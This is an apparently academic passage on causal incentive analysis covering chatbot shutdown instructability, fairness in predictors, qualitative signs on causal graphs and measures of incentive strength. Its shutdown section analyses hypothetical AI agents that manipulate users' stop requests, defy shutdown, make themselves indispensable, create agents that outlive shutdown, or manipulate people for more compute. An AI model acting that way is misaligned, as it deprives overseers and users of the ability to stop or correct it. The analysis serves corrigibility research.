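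Without manipulation, *H* = *L*, so users ask for what they want. If the chatbot obeys, setting *O* = *H*, it talks only to users who like it, and the user's expected utility is 1/2. If it does the reverse, setting *O* = 1 − *H*, it leaves the users who like it and stays with those who don't, and the expected utility is −1/2. Both policies respond to *H* as fully as a yes-or-no decision can, because changing the request always changes the decision.

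An incentive depends on the agent's own utility *U*. We fix *M* at 0 because Carey handles problems with several decisions by fixing the policy for all but one of them. If *U* = *V*, obeying is the only optimal policy. If the operator instead gives the chatbot 1 point for each unhappy user it keeps talking, and takes away 1 point for the computing time it spends on each happy one, then *U* = −*V* and doing the reverse is the only optimal policy. Both cases have the same graph and a response incentive on *H*.

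A designer can use the graphical criterion to identify a chatbot that will ignore the request, but not to distinguish one that will obey it from one that will defy it. Suppose the chatbot's utility is conversation time, so that *U* = *S*. Then *H* is a nonrequisite observation, because given the chatbot's decision, the request provides no further information about how long the conversation lasts. The graph therefore rules out a response incentive, and the optimal policy is to keep talking regardless of what the user says.

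### When one influence reverses another

If the chatbot manipulates the user, *H* = 1 − *L*, so users who dislike the conversation ask for more of it and users who like it ask to stop. Obeying now gives the user −1/2. Doing the reverse gives 1/2, because the chatbot undoes its own distortion and ends up with *O* = *L*. In general, let *I* be 0 if the chatbot obeys and 1 if it does the reverse. The user's expected utility is then

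$$\mathbb{E}[V] = \tfrac{1}{2}(-1)^{M+I}$$

Neither influence is good or bad by itself. Manipulation harms the user if the chatbot obeys, and helps the user if the chatbot does the opposite of what it is told. A plus or minus sign on the arrow from *L* to *H* would not show whether an influence is good or bad, because manipulation changes that sign from plus to minus.

A chatbot with *U* = *V* would be indifferent between obeying a user it has left alone and manipulating the user, then doing the opposite of what the user asks. This tie depends on manipulation working every time. Suppose it works on only a fraction *q* of users, and the chatbot can't tell which. Manipulating users and doing the opposite then gives an expected utility of *q*/2 − (1 − *q*)/2 = *q* − 1/2, which is negative if *q* is below a half. Leaving users alone and obeying gives 1/2 whatever *q* is.

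Carey and Everitt use a similar case, with three possible preferences instead of two, to argue against cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which the agent maximises a person's utility while learning what it is. An agent that is wrong about how manipulation distorts the person's reports gets an expected utility of −2/3, while one that follows the reports without any manipulation gets 2/3.

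### Obedience, vigilance and caution

The chatbot is an example of what Carey and Everitt call a shutdown problem, which is a SCIM with a directed path from the agent's first decision through the human's request, the agent's second decision and the shutdown event to the human's utility. They keep the second decision separate from the shutdown event because the decision may not determine whether shutdown happens. The agent may have created other agents that keep running after it complies, or the human may be able to unplug it if it refuses.

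A policy is *beneficial* if the human's expected utility under it is at least zero, where zero is neutral. Three conditions together guarantee that a policy is beneficial.

- *Obedience*: the agent is certain to shut down if the request is set to "stop", so $P_\pi(S = 0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H = 0)) = 1$.
- *Vigilance*: the human asks the agent to stop whenever stopping has the higher expected utility, given the information $\mathrm{pa}^H$ that the human has:

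$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V \mid \mathrm{pa}^H] < \mathbb{E}_\pi[V_{S=0} \mid \mathrm{pa}^H] \implies H = 0$$

- *Caution*: the human can shut the agent down without ending up below the neutral level on average, so $\mathbb{E}_\pi[V_{S=0}] \geq 0$.

A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient, it is cautious, and it ensures that the human is vigilant with probability one. Vigilance is a property of the human, but the agent's policy affects it by changing what the human knows and when stopping would be better.

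Unlike a response incentive, obedience specifies how the agent must react. But obedience doesn't strictly require a response. An agent that always shuts down is obedient although it responds to nothing, and so is an agent that the human can unplug. Carey's thesis describes obedience as requiring the system to respond to any shutdown instruction, but this holds only for agents that sometimes keep running and that shut down by their own decision.

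Honesty also requires more than responsiveness. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as honest only if the agent considers it the most probable, so it isn't enough for the answer to vary with the evidence. The paper proves that even error-free feedback in training may produce an agent that gives the answers its evaluator would accept, if the evaluator would make mistakes in other situations.

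To prove that the three conditions guarantee benefit, we split the human's possible situations into those where stopping is better and those where it isn't. Where stopping is better, a vigilant human asks for it and an obedient agent stops, so the human gets exactly the utility of a shutdown. In the other situations, the human's expected utility is at least that of a shutdown. Overall, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[V] \geq \mathbb{E}_\pi[V_{S=0}]$, and by caution the right-hand side is at least zero.

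Applied to the chatbot's four policies, the conditions give the following.

| Policy | Obedient | User vigilant | Cautious | User's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| don't manipulate, obey | yes | yes | yes | 1/2 |
| don't manipulate, reverse | no | yes | yes | −1/2 |
| manipulate, obey | yes | no | yes | −1/2 |
| manipulate, reverse | no | yes | yes | 1/2 |

Dropping the obedience condition would allow a chatbot that defies an accurate request, and dropping the vigilance condition would allow one that follows a request it has corrupted. In the last row, the user counts as vigilant only because the chatbot already stops for everyone who dislikes it, so the user never needs to ask it to stop. That row also shows that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary for benefit.

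Caution is needed because an agent can make itself indispensable. Suppose a chatbot takes over a user's medical care so completely that the user's utility is −1 if it continues and −2 if it shuts down. A vigilant user does not ask it to stop, so even a perfectly obedient chatbot can leave the user at −1.

The guarantee is modest, since an agent that never does anything satisfies all three conditions. Carey and Everitt also point out that a shutdown instructable agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human need not object as long as the combined result is better than a shutdown.

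The proof would still work with a weaker kind of obedience that covers only the requests people actually make, but the definition uses an intervention on *H* because people may change their minds. A policy is *non-obstructive* for a given change in the human's values and behaviour if, after the change, the human does at least as well as under a shutdown. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that leaves a vigilant human vigilant. Manipulating and reversing fails this test because, if the user came to care only about whether the chatbot obeys, this policy would give −1 every time, compared with an average of 0 for a shutdown.

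### What the graph can and cannot settle

All four policies in the table operate in the same graph, so the graph doesn't show whether the chatbot is obedient or its user is vigilant. Removing the arrow from *M* to *H* prevents the chatbot from manipulating the request, but it doesn't make the user vigilant. If the button is confusingly labelled, the user might still have *H* = 1 − *L*, and an obedient chatbot would then give that user −1/2.

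Obedience depends on the agent's policy and on the function that turns its decision into a shutdown. If other agents would carry on its work, that function returns *S* = 1 whatever the agent decides. Checking obedience requires a definition of shutdown, but not knowledge of what the human wants. Shutdown is hard to define for some systems, such as one that runs an electricity network.

Carey and Everitt call vigilance and caution "value-laden" because both contain the human's utility *V*. They propose an algorithm that maximises any chosen objective subject to the three conditions, and prove that it returns a shutdown instructable policy if one exists. But running it directly requires knowing *V*, and a designer who knew *V* could build an agent to maximise it instead. Carey and Everitt accept this, and offer the definitions as a target for methods that need less information. AI advisers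 that debate a plan's merits might help people stay vigilant, and penalties for large or irreversible effects might make an agent more cautious. Removing the agent's incentive to influence the request, as utility indifference does, doesn't guarantee vigilance.

The conditions describe behaviour and its consequences, so they don't assume that the agent maximises anything, and testing them doesn't require access to its internals. The drawback is that they apply to a particular agent with a particular human. The same chatbot could be shutdown instructable with an attentive user but not with a distracted one.

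### Widening or narrowing a disparity

In the earlier example of the university's grade predictor, the designers do not want the predictor to respond to race at all. But a response incentive on race does not show whether changing an applicant's race would raise or lower the prediction, or whether predictions differ between racial groups by more or less than actual grades do.

Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, address the size of the gap. They study *introduced unfairness*, meaning unfairness in a model's predictions beyond what was already in the outcomes it learned to predict. Let *A* be a sensitive attribute with a baseline group $a_0$ and a marginalised group $a_1$, let *Y* be the true outcome and let $\hat{Y}$ be the prediction. The *average total variation* of a variable *W* is the difference between the groups' averages:

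$$\mathrm{ATV}(W) = \mathbb{E}[W \mid A = a_1] - \mathbb{E}[W \mid A = a_0]$$

*Introduced total variation* compares the size of the gap in predictions with the size of the gap in outcomes:

$$\mathrm{ITV} = |\mathrm{ATV}(\hat{Y})| - |\mathrm{ATV}(Y)|$$

It is positive if the predictor widens the gap, zero if it reproduces it and negative if it narrows it.

In their hiring example, a model predicts from an applicant's degree whether the applicant will pass a test. Of the men, 80% studied maths and 20% statistics, and for the women the proportions are reversed. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so men's pass rate is only 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 higher than women's. If the training objective penalises squared error, the best predictor outputs those two probabilities and reproduces the gap. If the objective instead counts wrong yes-or-no answers, the best predictor predicts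 that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. The gap in predictions is then 0.6, fifty times the real gap in pass rates.

Another of their models scores CVs by imitating human reviewers. The reviewers value the two degrees equally, at 5 points, but unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. The model's only input is the degree. If equal numbers of applicants have each degree, and again 80% of mathematicians are men and 80% of statisticians are women, the best predictor under squared error gives mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4. The average gap between men and women is then 0.72 points, compared with 2 points in the reviewers' scores.

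| Model | Penalty in training | Gap in outcomes | Gap in predictions | ITV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hiring test | squared error | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0 |
| hiring test | wrong answers | 0.012 | 0.6 | 0.588 |
| CV scores | squared error | 2 | 0.72 | −1.28 |

Every row has a response incentive on gender, because gender affects some applicants' degrees and the best predictor depends on the degree. All three models also fit a single graph. The CV model needs an arrow from gender to the outcome, and the hiring models can include the same arrow if their outcome function ignores gender. The sign of the ITV therefore distinguishes cases that share both a graph and a response incentive.

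Because the ITV uses absolute values, it doesn't show which group the gap favours. If one group's actual grades were 5 points lower on average than the other's, and the model predicted them to be 5 points higher, the ITV would be zero. A narrower gap can also hide a new unfairness. Most statisticians in the data are women, so the CV model marks down every statistician, even though the degrees are equally valuable. Ashurst and colleagues therefore define a second measure, which measures the effect along chosen paths, and find an introduced effect of 0.72 through the degree.

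The graphical criterion from Ashurst and colleagues gives less information than their measure. It depends on requisite features, which are inputs that could be useful for the prediction. A graph is compatible with a model in which every optimal predictor widens the gap if and only if some requisite feature is d-connected to the sensitive attribute, meaning that the graph allows the two to be statistically related. Without such a feature, some optimal predictor doesn't widen the gap. With one, the gap may widen, narrow or stay the same, as the table shows. They acknowledge that the criterion can only exclude an incentive, and that confirming one requires the data distribution.

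They get a stronger result by using one fact about the parameters. Under some penalties, including squared error, the optimal prediction is the expected outcome given the inputs. For the gap to widen under such a penalty, the sensitive attribute must also not be an input, and it must remain d-connected to the utility given the inputs. If either condition fails, their proof shows that each group's average prediction equals its average outcome, so the predictor reproduces the gap exactly, including its direction.

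This extra fact is useful for the grade predictor. In that graph, race is related to grades only through the high school, which the predictor sees, so under squared error the predictions differ between racial groups by exactly as much as the grades do. If the university hides the high school, the predictor sees only gender, which has no bearing on grades. The best predictor then gives everyone the same prediction, and the gap in predictions disappears. If the university keeps the high school but asks for a pass-or-fail prediction and penalises wrong answers, the gap may widen as it did in the hiring test.

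One remedy that follows from the same result is to give the predictor the sensitive attribute, which looks wrong from the standpoint of response incentives. In another example, a model predicts whether students will pass a final music test from an initial test that is biased against women. Men and women are equally talented and do equally well on the final test, but 10% of talented women fail the initial test, while no talented men do. Under squared error, the average prediction is 0.04 lower for women than for men. If the model is also given gender, it can correct for the bias. It then responds to gender directly as well as through the initial test, and this additional response removes the gap. Women who failed the initial test get a prediction of 0.14 instead of 0.10, but those who passed get a slightly lower one, 0.903 instead of 0.905.

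Ashurst and colleagues also estimated how often the gap widens when the graph permits it. They generated 1,000 random six-variable models that met the general criterion and 1,000 that met the stricter criterion for penalties like squared error. The ITV exceeded 0.01 in 20% of the first set, which used a penalty for wrong answers, and in 16% of the second. An argument like Meek's rules out only values of exactly zero, so it could not have shown that widening is nearly universal. Widening requires a positive value, which a large share of the possible models can lack.

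## Putting plus and minus signs on the arrows

The operator of the video service can record that advertisements annoy subscribers by putting a minus sign on the arrow from advertisements to satisfaction. Signs are close to the least information an analyst can add to a graph, because they give the direction of each effect but not its size. A *parametric refinement* is an incentive criterion that uses the graph and some information about its parameters, such as signs.

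The rules for combining signs come from research on qualitative probabilistic networks (QPNs). *Graphical inference in qualitative probabilistic networks* (Wellman, 1990) describes QPNs as abstractions of influence diagrams. A QPN keeps the arrows and replaces the numbers with signs, so an analyst can apply the same rules to a CID.

### What a sign asserts

Let *A* and *B* be variables with the values 0 and 1. The arrow from *A* to *B* gets a plus if, for every combination *x* of values of *B*'s other direct causes,

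$$\Pr(B=1 \mid A=1, x) \geq \Pr(B=1 \mid A=0, x)$$

A minus reverses the inequality, and a 0 makes it an equality. The sign "?" covers everything else, including unknown effects and effects that are positive in some contexts and negative in others. The inequality isn't strict, so a plus is compatible with no effect.

If *B* has more than two values, they need an order. A plus on the arrow from *A* to *B* then means that raising *A* makes *B* at least as likely to exceed any given threshold. A higher average would not be enough, because *A* could raise the average of *B* and still lower *C*, even if the arrow from *B* to *C* is also a plus. Suppose raising *A* changes *B* from always being 5 to being 0 or 12 with equal probability, which raises the average from 5 to 6. If *C* is 1 when *B* is at least 4 and 0 otherwise, then raising *B* never lowers *C*, but raising *A* cuts the probability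 that *C* is 1 from 1 to 1/2.

VanderWeele and Robins (2009), in *Properties of Monotonic Effects on Directed Acyclic Graphs*, distinguish two kinds of signed causal effect. *A* has a positive *monotonic effect* on *Y* if raising *A* never lowers the output of *Y*'s function, whatever values the other parents and the noise term take. The noise term stands for everything else that differs between individuals, so the effect holds for every individual. A positive *weak* monotonic effect concerns only probabilities and is essentially Wellman's plus sign.

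Suppose the video service emails subscribers who may be about to cancel. Of these subscribers, 20% would have left but the email persuades them to stay, and 5% would have stayed but it reminds them to leave. The share who stay rises by 15 percentage points, so the effect is weakly positive, though not positive for everyone. The service can't discover this split by experiment, because each subscriber either gets the email or doesn't. VanderWeele and Robins note that data cannot establish a monotonic effect of the stronger kind. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses by the probabilities, so weak effects are enough to predict its choice.

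Researchers sometimes assume the stronger kind anyway, because it lets them draw conclusions that the graph alone does not support. VanderWeele and Robins (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Causation and Directed Acyclic Graphs*, discuss a study of 300 pairs of siblings that asked whether manic-depressive disorder and binge eating have a shared familial cause. The two disorders could be correlated across siblings with or without a shared cause. The investigators assumed that the separate causes of each disorder never prevented it in anyone. Under that assumption, and if a certain kind of interaction was also absent, a particular covariance could be positive only if there was a shared cause. The estimate was positive, which was evidence for a shared cause.

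A weak monotonic effect is still a stronger condition than a positive average effect. In an invented example from *Introducing Situational Influences in QPNs* (2003), a training session raises the probability of feeling well from 0.75 to 0.90 for a fit person and lowers it from 0.35 to 0.05 for an unfit person. Training therefore lowers the overall probability from 0.51 to 0.39 if 40% of people are fit, but raises it from 0.67 to 0.73 if 80% are. The arrow from training to well-being can't have a plus or a minus sign in either case, because the direction of the effect depends on fitness. VanderWeele and Robins prove that, in general, a signed arrow rules out any such reversal.

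A *situational* sign is valid in the current state of knowledge. In the example, it would be a minus when nothing is known about the person, and a plus once the person turns out to be fit. *Upgrading Ambiguous Signs in QPNs* (2012) shows that an algorithm can pass signs along such arrows by the usual rules. However, the sign may change with the next observation, or when the same system serves a different population.

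### Multiplying and adding

To find the sign of a path, multiply the signs of its arrows. With two-valued variables and a chain *A* → *B* → *C*, the reason is a short identity:

$$\Pr(c \mid a) - \Pr(c \mid \bar a) = [\Pr(c \mid b) - \Pr(c \mid \bar b)]\,[\Pr(b \mid a) - \Pr(b \mid \bar a)]$$

Here *a* means *A* = 1 and *ā* means *A* = 0, and likewise for the other letters. The effect of *A* on *C* is the product of the two effects on the path between them, so its sign is the product of their signs. If several paths connect the same two variables, their effects add up, and the total may have either sign when some effects are positive and others negative.

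| Signs | Along one path | Across parallel paths |
|---|---|---|
| + and + | + | + |
| + and − | − | ? |
| − and − | + | − |
| + and 0 | 0 | + |
| − and 0 | 0 | − |
| ? and + (or −) | ? | ? |
| ? and 0 | 0 | ? |

Nothing but a 0 further along the path can remove a "?", so one unknown arrow can leave much of a large network undetermined.

### Which way the agent moves a variable

In the running model, where *X* = *aD* and *U* = *bX* + *cD*, the indirect route from the decision to utility has the sign of *ab*, and the direct route has the sign of *c*. These signs give the following results for the video service's four decisions.

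| Decision | *D* → *X* | *X* → *U* | *D* → *U* | Overall effect on *U* | Agent | *X* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| better recommendations | + | + | 0 | + | acts | rises |
| autoplay | + | + | 0 | + | acts | rises |
| advertisements | − | + | + | ? | undetermined | falls or stays |
| human curators | + | + | − | ? | undetermined | rises or stays |

In the first two rows, the signs determine the direction, which the graph could not. If the signs are strict, meaning that the effects are not zero, they also establish that an ICI on *X* is present and not merely admitted by the graph. In the other two rows, the routes conflict, but the last column still excludes one direction because the agent can only act or do nothing, and acting moves *X* only one way.

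Even that conclusion fails if the agent can move in both directions from the baseline. Suppose the service already runs some advertisements and can run more (*D* = 1), fewer (*D* = −1) or the same number (*D* = 0). If advertisers pay 3 for the extra advertisements and the annoyance costs 1, the agent runs more and satisfaction falls. If they pay only 0.5, it runs fewer and satisfaction rises. The signs are the same in both cases, so no criterion that uses only signs can give the right direction for both.

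When the direct route is absent or agrees with the indirect one, such an agent moves *X* in whichever direction increases its utility. If a higher *X* is good for the agent, it raises *X* by choosing *D* = 1 or *D* = −1, depending on the sign of *a*. People usually expect an agent with an incentive on *X* to behave this way, and we can use the signs to tell when that expectation is safe.

The signs also distinguish the two earlier recommenders, which shared a graph, a best choice, a click rate and an ICI of the same size. In the first population, political posts make heated opinions more likely, heated users click more on either kind of post, and users in either mood click more on political posts. All three arrows have a plus, so the recommender shows political posts and leaves users more heated. In the second population, political posts make heated opinions less likely, and heated users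 click less. The two minuses on the indirect route multiply to a plus, so the recommender still shows political posts, but they leave users calmer. An analyst could get both answers without knowing the probabilities.

Recommendations and autoplay still have identical signs. To tell them apart, an analyst also has to put signs on the arrows into the principal's utility *V*.

If a decision has more than two options and every path from it to utility is positive, a higher option is never worse for the agent, so the highest available one is optimal. Such signs therefore settle a decision only when the best option is the highest or lowest available. Most real decisions have costs that eventually outweigh the benefits, so their total sign is "?".

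Signs can still rule out many policies in such problems. *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Wellman, 2013), which dates from the 1980s, describes a patient who may have a disease. A treatment makes a cure more likely but may have side effects, and a test gives some indication of the disease but may cause complications. The doctor can test or not, and can treat always, never, only after a positive result or only after a negative one, so there are nominally eight strategies. The signs eliminate all but three: do nothing, treat without testing, or test and treat if the result is positive.

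The hardest strategy to eliminate is to test and treat only those who test negative, because no single alternative is better in every case. Wellman compares it with skipping the test and treating patients at random, with a probability equal to the chance that a sick patient tests negative. Sick patients get the treatment as often as before. Healthy patients get it no more often, since they test negative at least as often as sick ones, and nobody risks the test's complications. Random treatment is therefore at least as good as the original strategy. It can't be better than both treating everyone and treating no one, so one of those must also be at least as good as the original strategy. The choice among the three remaining strategies is a trade-off that depends on how common the disease is and how bad the side effects are.

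### When a higher signal leads to a higher decision

With a response incentive, the question is instead whether the agent chooses more or less of something when an observed signal goes up. The answer depends on how the signal changes the *gain* from a higher decision, not on the sign of the decision's effect on utility.

An agent that sees the signal *s* and chooses the decision *d* has expected utility *u*(*d*, *s*). This function has *increasing differences* if, for any two decisions *d′* > *d*, the gain *u*(*d′*, *s*) − *u*(*d*, *s*) never falls as *s* rises. Donald Topkis proved in the 1970s that, if so, the optimal decision does not fall when the signal rises. Economists call results of this kind monotone comparative statics.

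The proof is short when the decision is a single number. Let *d′* be optimal at a low signal. Moving up to *d′* from any lower decision loses nothing at the low signal, because *d′* is optimal there. Increasing differences implies that the same move loses nothing at a higher signal. So at the higher signal, some optimal decision is at least as high as *d′*, and if only one decision is optimal, it is at least as high as *d′*.

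Paul Milgrom and Chris Shannon showed in 1994 that the size of the gain doesn't matter. It is enough that whenever a higher decision is better than a lower one at some signal, it is also better at every higher signal.

Medicine is a good test case because increasing a dose often helps up to a point and then harms. Suppose an automated dispenser sees the severity *s* of an illness and then chooses a dose *d* of 0, 1, 2 or 3. Its utility is the patient's health, 2*sd* − *d*².

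| Severity | Dose 0 | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Best dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 3 |

The arrow from dose to health must be marked "?", because for the two milder grades health rises and then falls as the dose increases. But the health gained from one more unit of medicine, 2*s* − 2*d* − 1, rises by 2 with each grade of severity. An analyst who knew only that extra medicine does more good (or less harm) in sicker patients could predict that the dispenser would never give a sicker patient a smaller dose.

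QPNs have a sign for this condition too, called an *additive synergy*. *Decision Making in Qualitative Influence Diagrams* (Renooij and van der Gaag, 1998) uses it when the ordinary signs leave a decision open. In its example, a doctor decides whether to remove a child's tonsils. The operation raises utility from 0.2 to 0.5 if the child has tonsillitis and lowers it from 1.0 to 0.5 otherwise, so its effect on utility is marked "?". But if the analyst knows that the effect changes direction, and that tonsillitis makes the operation more worthwhile, then even without the numbers, the operation must be right with tonsillitis and wrong without it.

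The synergy sign also distinguishes the obedient chatbot from the defiant one, which a response incentive on the request could not do. When the chatbot does not influence the user's request and shares the user's utility, it gains 1 by continuing if the user asks it to continue and loses 1 if the user asks it to stop. The gain rises with the request, so the chatbot doesn't do the reverse of what it is told. When its utility is the opposite of the user's, the gain and the chatbot's decision both fall with the request. The theorem excludes only a response in the wrong direction. A chatbot that gained 3 by continuing with a willing user and 1 with an unwilling one would have increasing differences and would never stop. To obey a request to stop, a chatbot must also lose utility by continuing after that request.

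Usually the agent sees only a noisy reading of the severity. If the reading has two values, a plus on the arrow from severity to reading means that a higher reading leads to a higher dose. With three values, this can fail. Suppose half of all patients have severity 1 and half have severity 3. Those with severity 1 get a low or a high reading, and those with severity 3 get a middle or a high one, with equal probability in each case. The arrow has a plus because the severe patients are more likely to get at least a middle reading and just as likely to get a high one. But a middle reading means the severity is 3, while a high reading is equally likely to come from either group, so the average severity is 2. With the same health function, the best doses for low, middle and high readings are 1, 3 and 2.

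The missing condition is that a higher reading must be at least as strong evidence of severe illness as a lower one. That is, the probability of a reading in severe cases, divided by its probability in mild cases, must not fall as the reading rises. In the example, this ratio rises from zero to infinity, then falls to one.

The response also depends on how the designer scores the agent. In *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks*, van der Gaag, Bodlaender and Feelders (2012, first published in 2004) give an example in which a diagnosis is 1, 2 or 3 in order of severity. The probabilities are 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40 before worse symptoms appear, and 0, 0.55 and 0.45 afterwards, so the whole distribution moves upwards. A system scored by squared error reports the average, which rises from 2.15 to 2.45. A system that scores a point only for the exact diagnosis reports the most likely one, which falls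 from 3 to 2. Squared-error scoring has increasing differences in the report and the true severity, but exact-match scoring does not.

A similar argument applies when a designer changes an objective. Suppose the agent's utility is *wX* + *C*, where *C* is everything else it earns, and the designer raises the weight from *w* to *w′*. Let the old optimal policy yield averages *x* and *k* for *X* and *C*, and let the new one yield *x′* and *k′*. Each policy is at least as good as the other under its own weight:

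$$wx + k \geq wx' + k', \qquad w'x' + k' \geq w'x + k$$

Adding the two inequalities gives (*w′* − *w*)(*x′* − *x*) ≥ 0, so the average of *X* doesn't fall. This holds for any graph and any signs, even where the routes conflict. If the video service rewards its agent with 4 instead of 1 per unit of satisfaction, the agent stops running advertisements that bring in 3, and satisfaction goes from −1 back to 0. The comparison is with the agent's earlier policy, so the result doesn't show whether satisfaction is higher or lower than it would be if the agent did nothing.

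### Peaks and categories

An agent's objective can peak at an intermediate value of a variable it influences. Suppose revenue rises with viewing time up to three hours a day and then falls, because subscribers who watch more than that burn out and cancel. The agent then pushes light viewers up towards three hours and heavy viewers down, so no single sign describes its effect on viewing time.

Wellman's notation lets the analyst limit a sign to a stated condition, such as a plus below three hours and a minus above. To use it, the analyst has to know roughly where revenue peaks and on which side of the peak each viewer starts. Replacing viewing time with its distance from three hours gives the arrow to revenue a minus, but it moves the "?" to the arrow from autoplay, because autoplay reduces the distance for light viewers and increases it for heavy ones.

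Sometimes a different scale helps. If a recommender pushes left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right, its effect has no single sign on a scale from left to right, because the direction depends on the user's original opinion. On a scale from moderate to extreme, the same effect gets a plus. The analyst has to choose the scale, and the second is more useful here because the designers are worried about users becoming more extreme. No change of scale gives a sign to the arrow from the chatbot user's values to the user's request, which keeps its "?" unless the analyst specifies whether the chatbot manipulates.

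Other variables, such as the topic of a video or the language of a reply, have no natural order. If such a variable has only two values, the analyst can order them either way. Swapping them flips the sign of every arrow into and out of the variable, but any path through it keeps its sign because it includes two of those arrows. If there are three or more topics, the analyst could rank them by how much revenue they bring in, which gives the arrow to revenue a plus by construction. But then the finding that the agent "raises" the topic means only that it moves viewers towards more profitable topics. And if sport is the most profitable topic for one group of viewers and music for another, no ranking gives that arrow a sign.

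### Strong and weak influences

When paths conflict, an analyst who knows which one is stronger can resolve the "?". *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution* (Renooij and van der Gaag, 2013, originally from 1999) sorts influences into strong ones, which change a probability by at least a cut-off δ, and weak ones, which change it by at most δ. Experts can sort the influences directly, without assigning δ a value.

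One example is a patient who takes antibiotics. The drug can cure typhoid fever, which causes diarrhoea, but it can also disturb the gut bacteria, which causes diarrhoea too. Ordinary signs give a minus on the first path and a plus on the second, so the combined sign is "?". With a cut-off of 0.30 between weak and strong influences, both influences on the typhoid path are strong and both on the bacterial path are weak. The typhoid path therefore lowers the probability of diarrhoea by at least 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, and the bacterial path raises it by at most 0.09, so the total effect can't be positive.

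The method tracks a path's length because effects shrink as they multiply. Two strong influences in a row guarantee a change of only δ², which may be smaller than one weak influence. In the advertising decision, suppose satisfaction and revenue are each either high or low. If advertisements have a strong direct effect on revenue and both influences on the route through satisfaction are weak, the direct effect is larger and the agent runs the advertisements. If the direct effect is weak and both influences through satisfaction are strong, the result is still "?", even though the indirect effect may well be stronger.

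Renooij and van der Gaag doubt that any purely qualitative method can resolve every trade-off. Their own method covers only two-valued variables, and its rule for adding signs is not associative, so the order in which an analyst combines three paths may affect the answer. They also describe two alternatives. Simon Parsons's method marks influences that make an outcome certain or impossible and so override all others. Chao-Lin Liu and Wellman's method uses the numerical probabilities wherever signs conflict, which resolves any trade-off but requires a complete numerical model. Marinescu and Wilson (2010), in *Order-of-Magnitude Influence Diagrams*, use a level of detail between signs and exact numbers, recording probabilities and utilities by order of magnitude.

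### The cost of checking

Once the analyst has the signs, working with them takes little computation. The standard algorithm passes signs from node to node. *Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs* (2013) points out that a node's sign can change at most twice, first from 0 to plus or minus and then to "?". The algorithm therefore visits each node no more than twice.

Checking one arrow against a numerical model is also easy, since it only requires comparing entries in one variable's probability table. Checking a whole model is much harder. Suppose a medical network has many observable symptoms, and its designers want to be sure that it is monotone, meaning that worse symptoms never make a severe diagnosis less likely. If the signs along all the relevant paths agree, the designers can tell from the signs alone. If the signs conflict, the network may still be monotone, because the positive influence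 may always outweigh the negative one.

van der Gaag and colleagues prove that deciding this is coNP^PP-complete in general. A problem in coNP is one where a counterexample, once found, is quick to verify, although finding one may take very long. Here even verifying a counterexample requires computing probabilities in the network, which is itself a hard problem. The question remains coNP-complete for networks in which at most one path connects any two variables.

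Their practical answer is an approximate algorithm that a user can stop at any time. If it reports that a network is monotone, that result is correct, and the longer it runs, the more likely it is to reach a decision. Running it on a real network for cancer patients helped them find a place where the model violated a monotone relationship that holds in the medical domain.

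## Measuring the strength of an incentive

An analyst who has a numerical model as well as signs can say how large an incentive is, not just whether it exists. Several existing quantities could serve as the measure, some in units of utility, some in the units of *X* and some in bits. Most of them don't show direction.

### Units of utility

Value of control and the natural indirect effect are both in units of the agent's utility. Value of control is never negative, because the agent could always leave *X* as it was, but the natural indirect effect can have either sign. The table gives both for the video service, assuming *X* can be −1, 0 or 1. The indirect effects are for a switch away from the agent's best choice, and the changes in *X* are relative to doing nothing.

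| Decision | Value of control | Indirect effect | Change in *X* | Distance *X* moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| better recommendations | 0 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| autoplay | 0 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| advertisements | 2 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| human curators | 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Better recommendations already make subscribers as satisfied as they can be, so further control over satisfaction is worth nothing to the agent, even though all its revenue comes through satisfaction. Value of control measures the influence an agent lacks rather than the influence it already has. It also depends on the range of values the analyst allows for *X*. If satisfaction could reach 10, the value of control for better recommendations would be 9.

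Utility has no natural unit. If the service counts its revenue in tenths of a cent instead of dollars, every utility is multiplied by 1,000. The value of control for advertisements goes from 2 to 2,000 and the indirect effect from 1 to 1,000, but the optimal policy is the same and satisfaction still falls by 1. A larger number for one agent therefore doesn't show that it has a stronger incentive than another agent.

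The strength of an incentive can also stay almost the same while the change it produces increases sharply. In the running model, let *a* = 1 and *c* = −1, so that acting raises *X* by 1 and directly lowers the agent's utility by 1. The agent does nothing if each unit of *X* is worth 0.99 to it, but if each unit is worth 1.01, it acts and *X* goes from 0 to 1. The size of the indirect effect differs by only 0.02 between the two cases. Raising the value of each unit from 1.01 to 1,000 would not change the agent's behaviour.

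Dividing the indirect effect of acting by its total effect gives a ratio without units. For advertisements, the indirect effect is −1 and the total effect is 2, so the ratio is −1/2. It is negative because the influence on satisfaction works against the agent's overall gain. But the ratio is unstable when the effects of the routes nearly cancel. If advertisers paid 1.01 instead of 3, it would be −100.

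### Distance from a baseline

Carey's impact incentive measures how far *X* moves, whatever that movement is worth to the agent. The analyst chooses a baseline policy π′, a distance function δ and a threshold *k*. There is an impact incentive on *X* if every optimal policy π satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(X_{\pi}(\varepsilon),\, X_{\pi'}(\varepsilon))\big] > k$$

where $X_\pi(\varepsilon)$ is the value of *X* under policy π when the noise terms have the setting ε. The formula contains an average, but Carey's wording adds "for some assignment ε", which suggests that one case above the threshold is enough. The two readings can differ a lot. If autoplay makes one subscriber in a thousand watch ten hours more, the average distance is 0.01 hours and the largest is 10.

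A graph admits an impact incentive on *X* if and only if *X* and some utility are both downstream of the decision. *X* and the utility needn't be on the same path, so the criterion includes side effects. If no utility is downstream of the decision, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, and an agent that follows the baseline has no impact.

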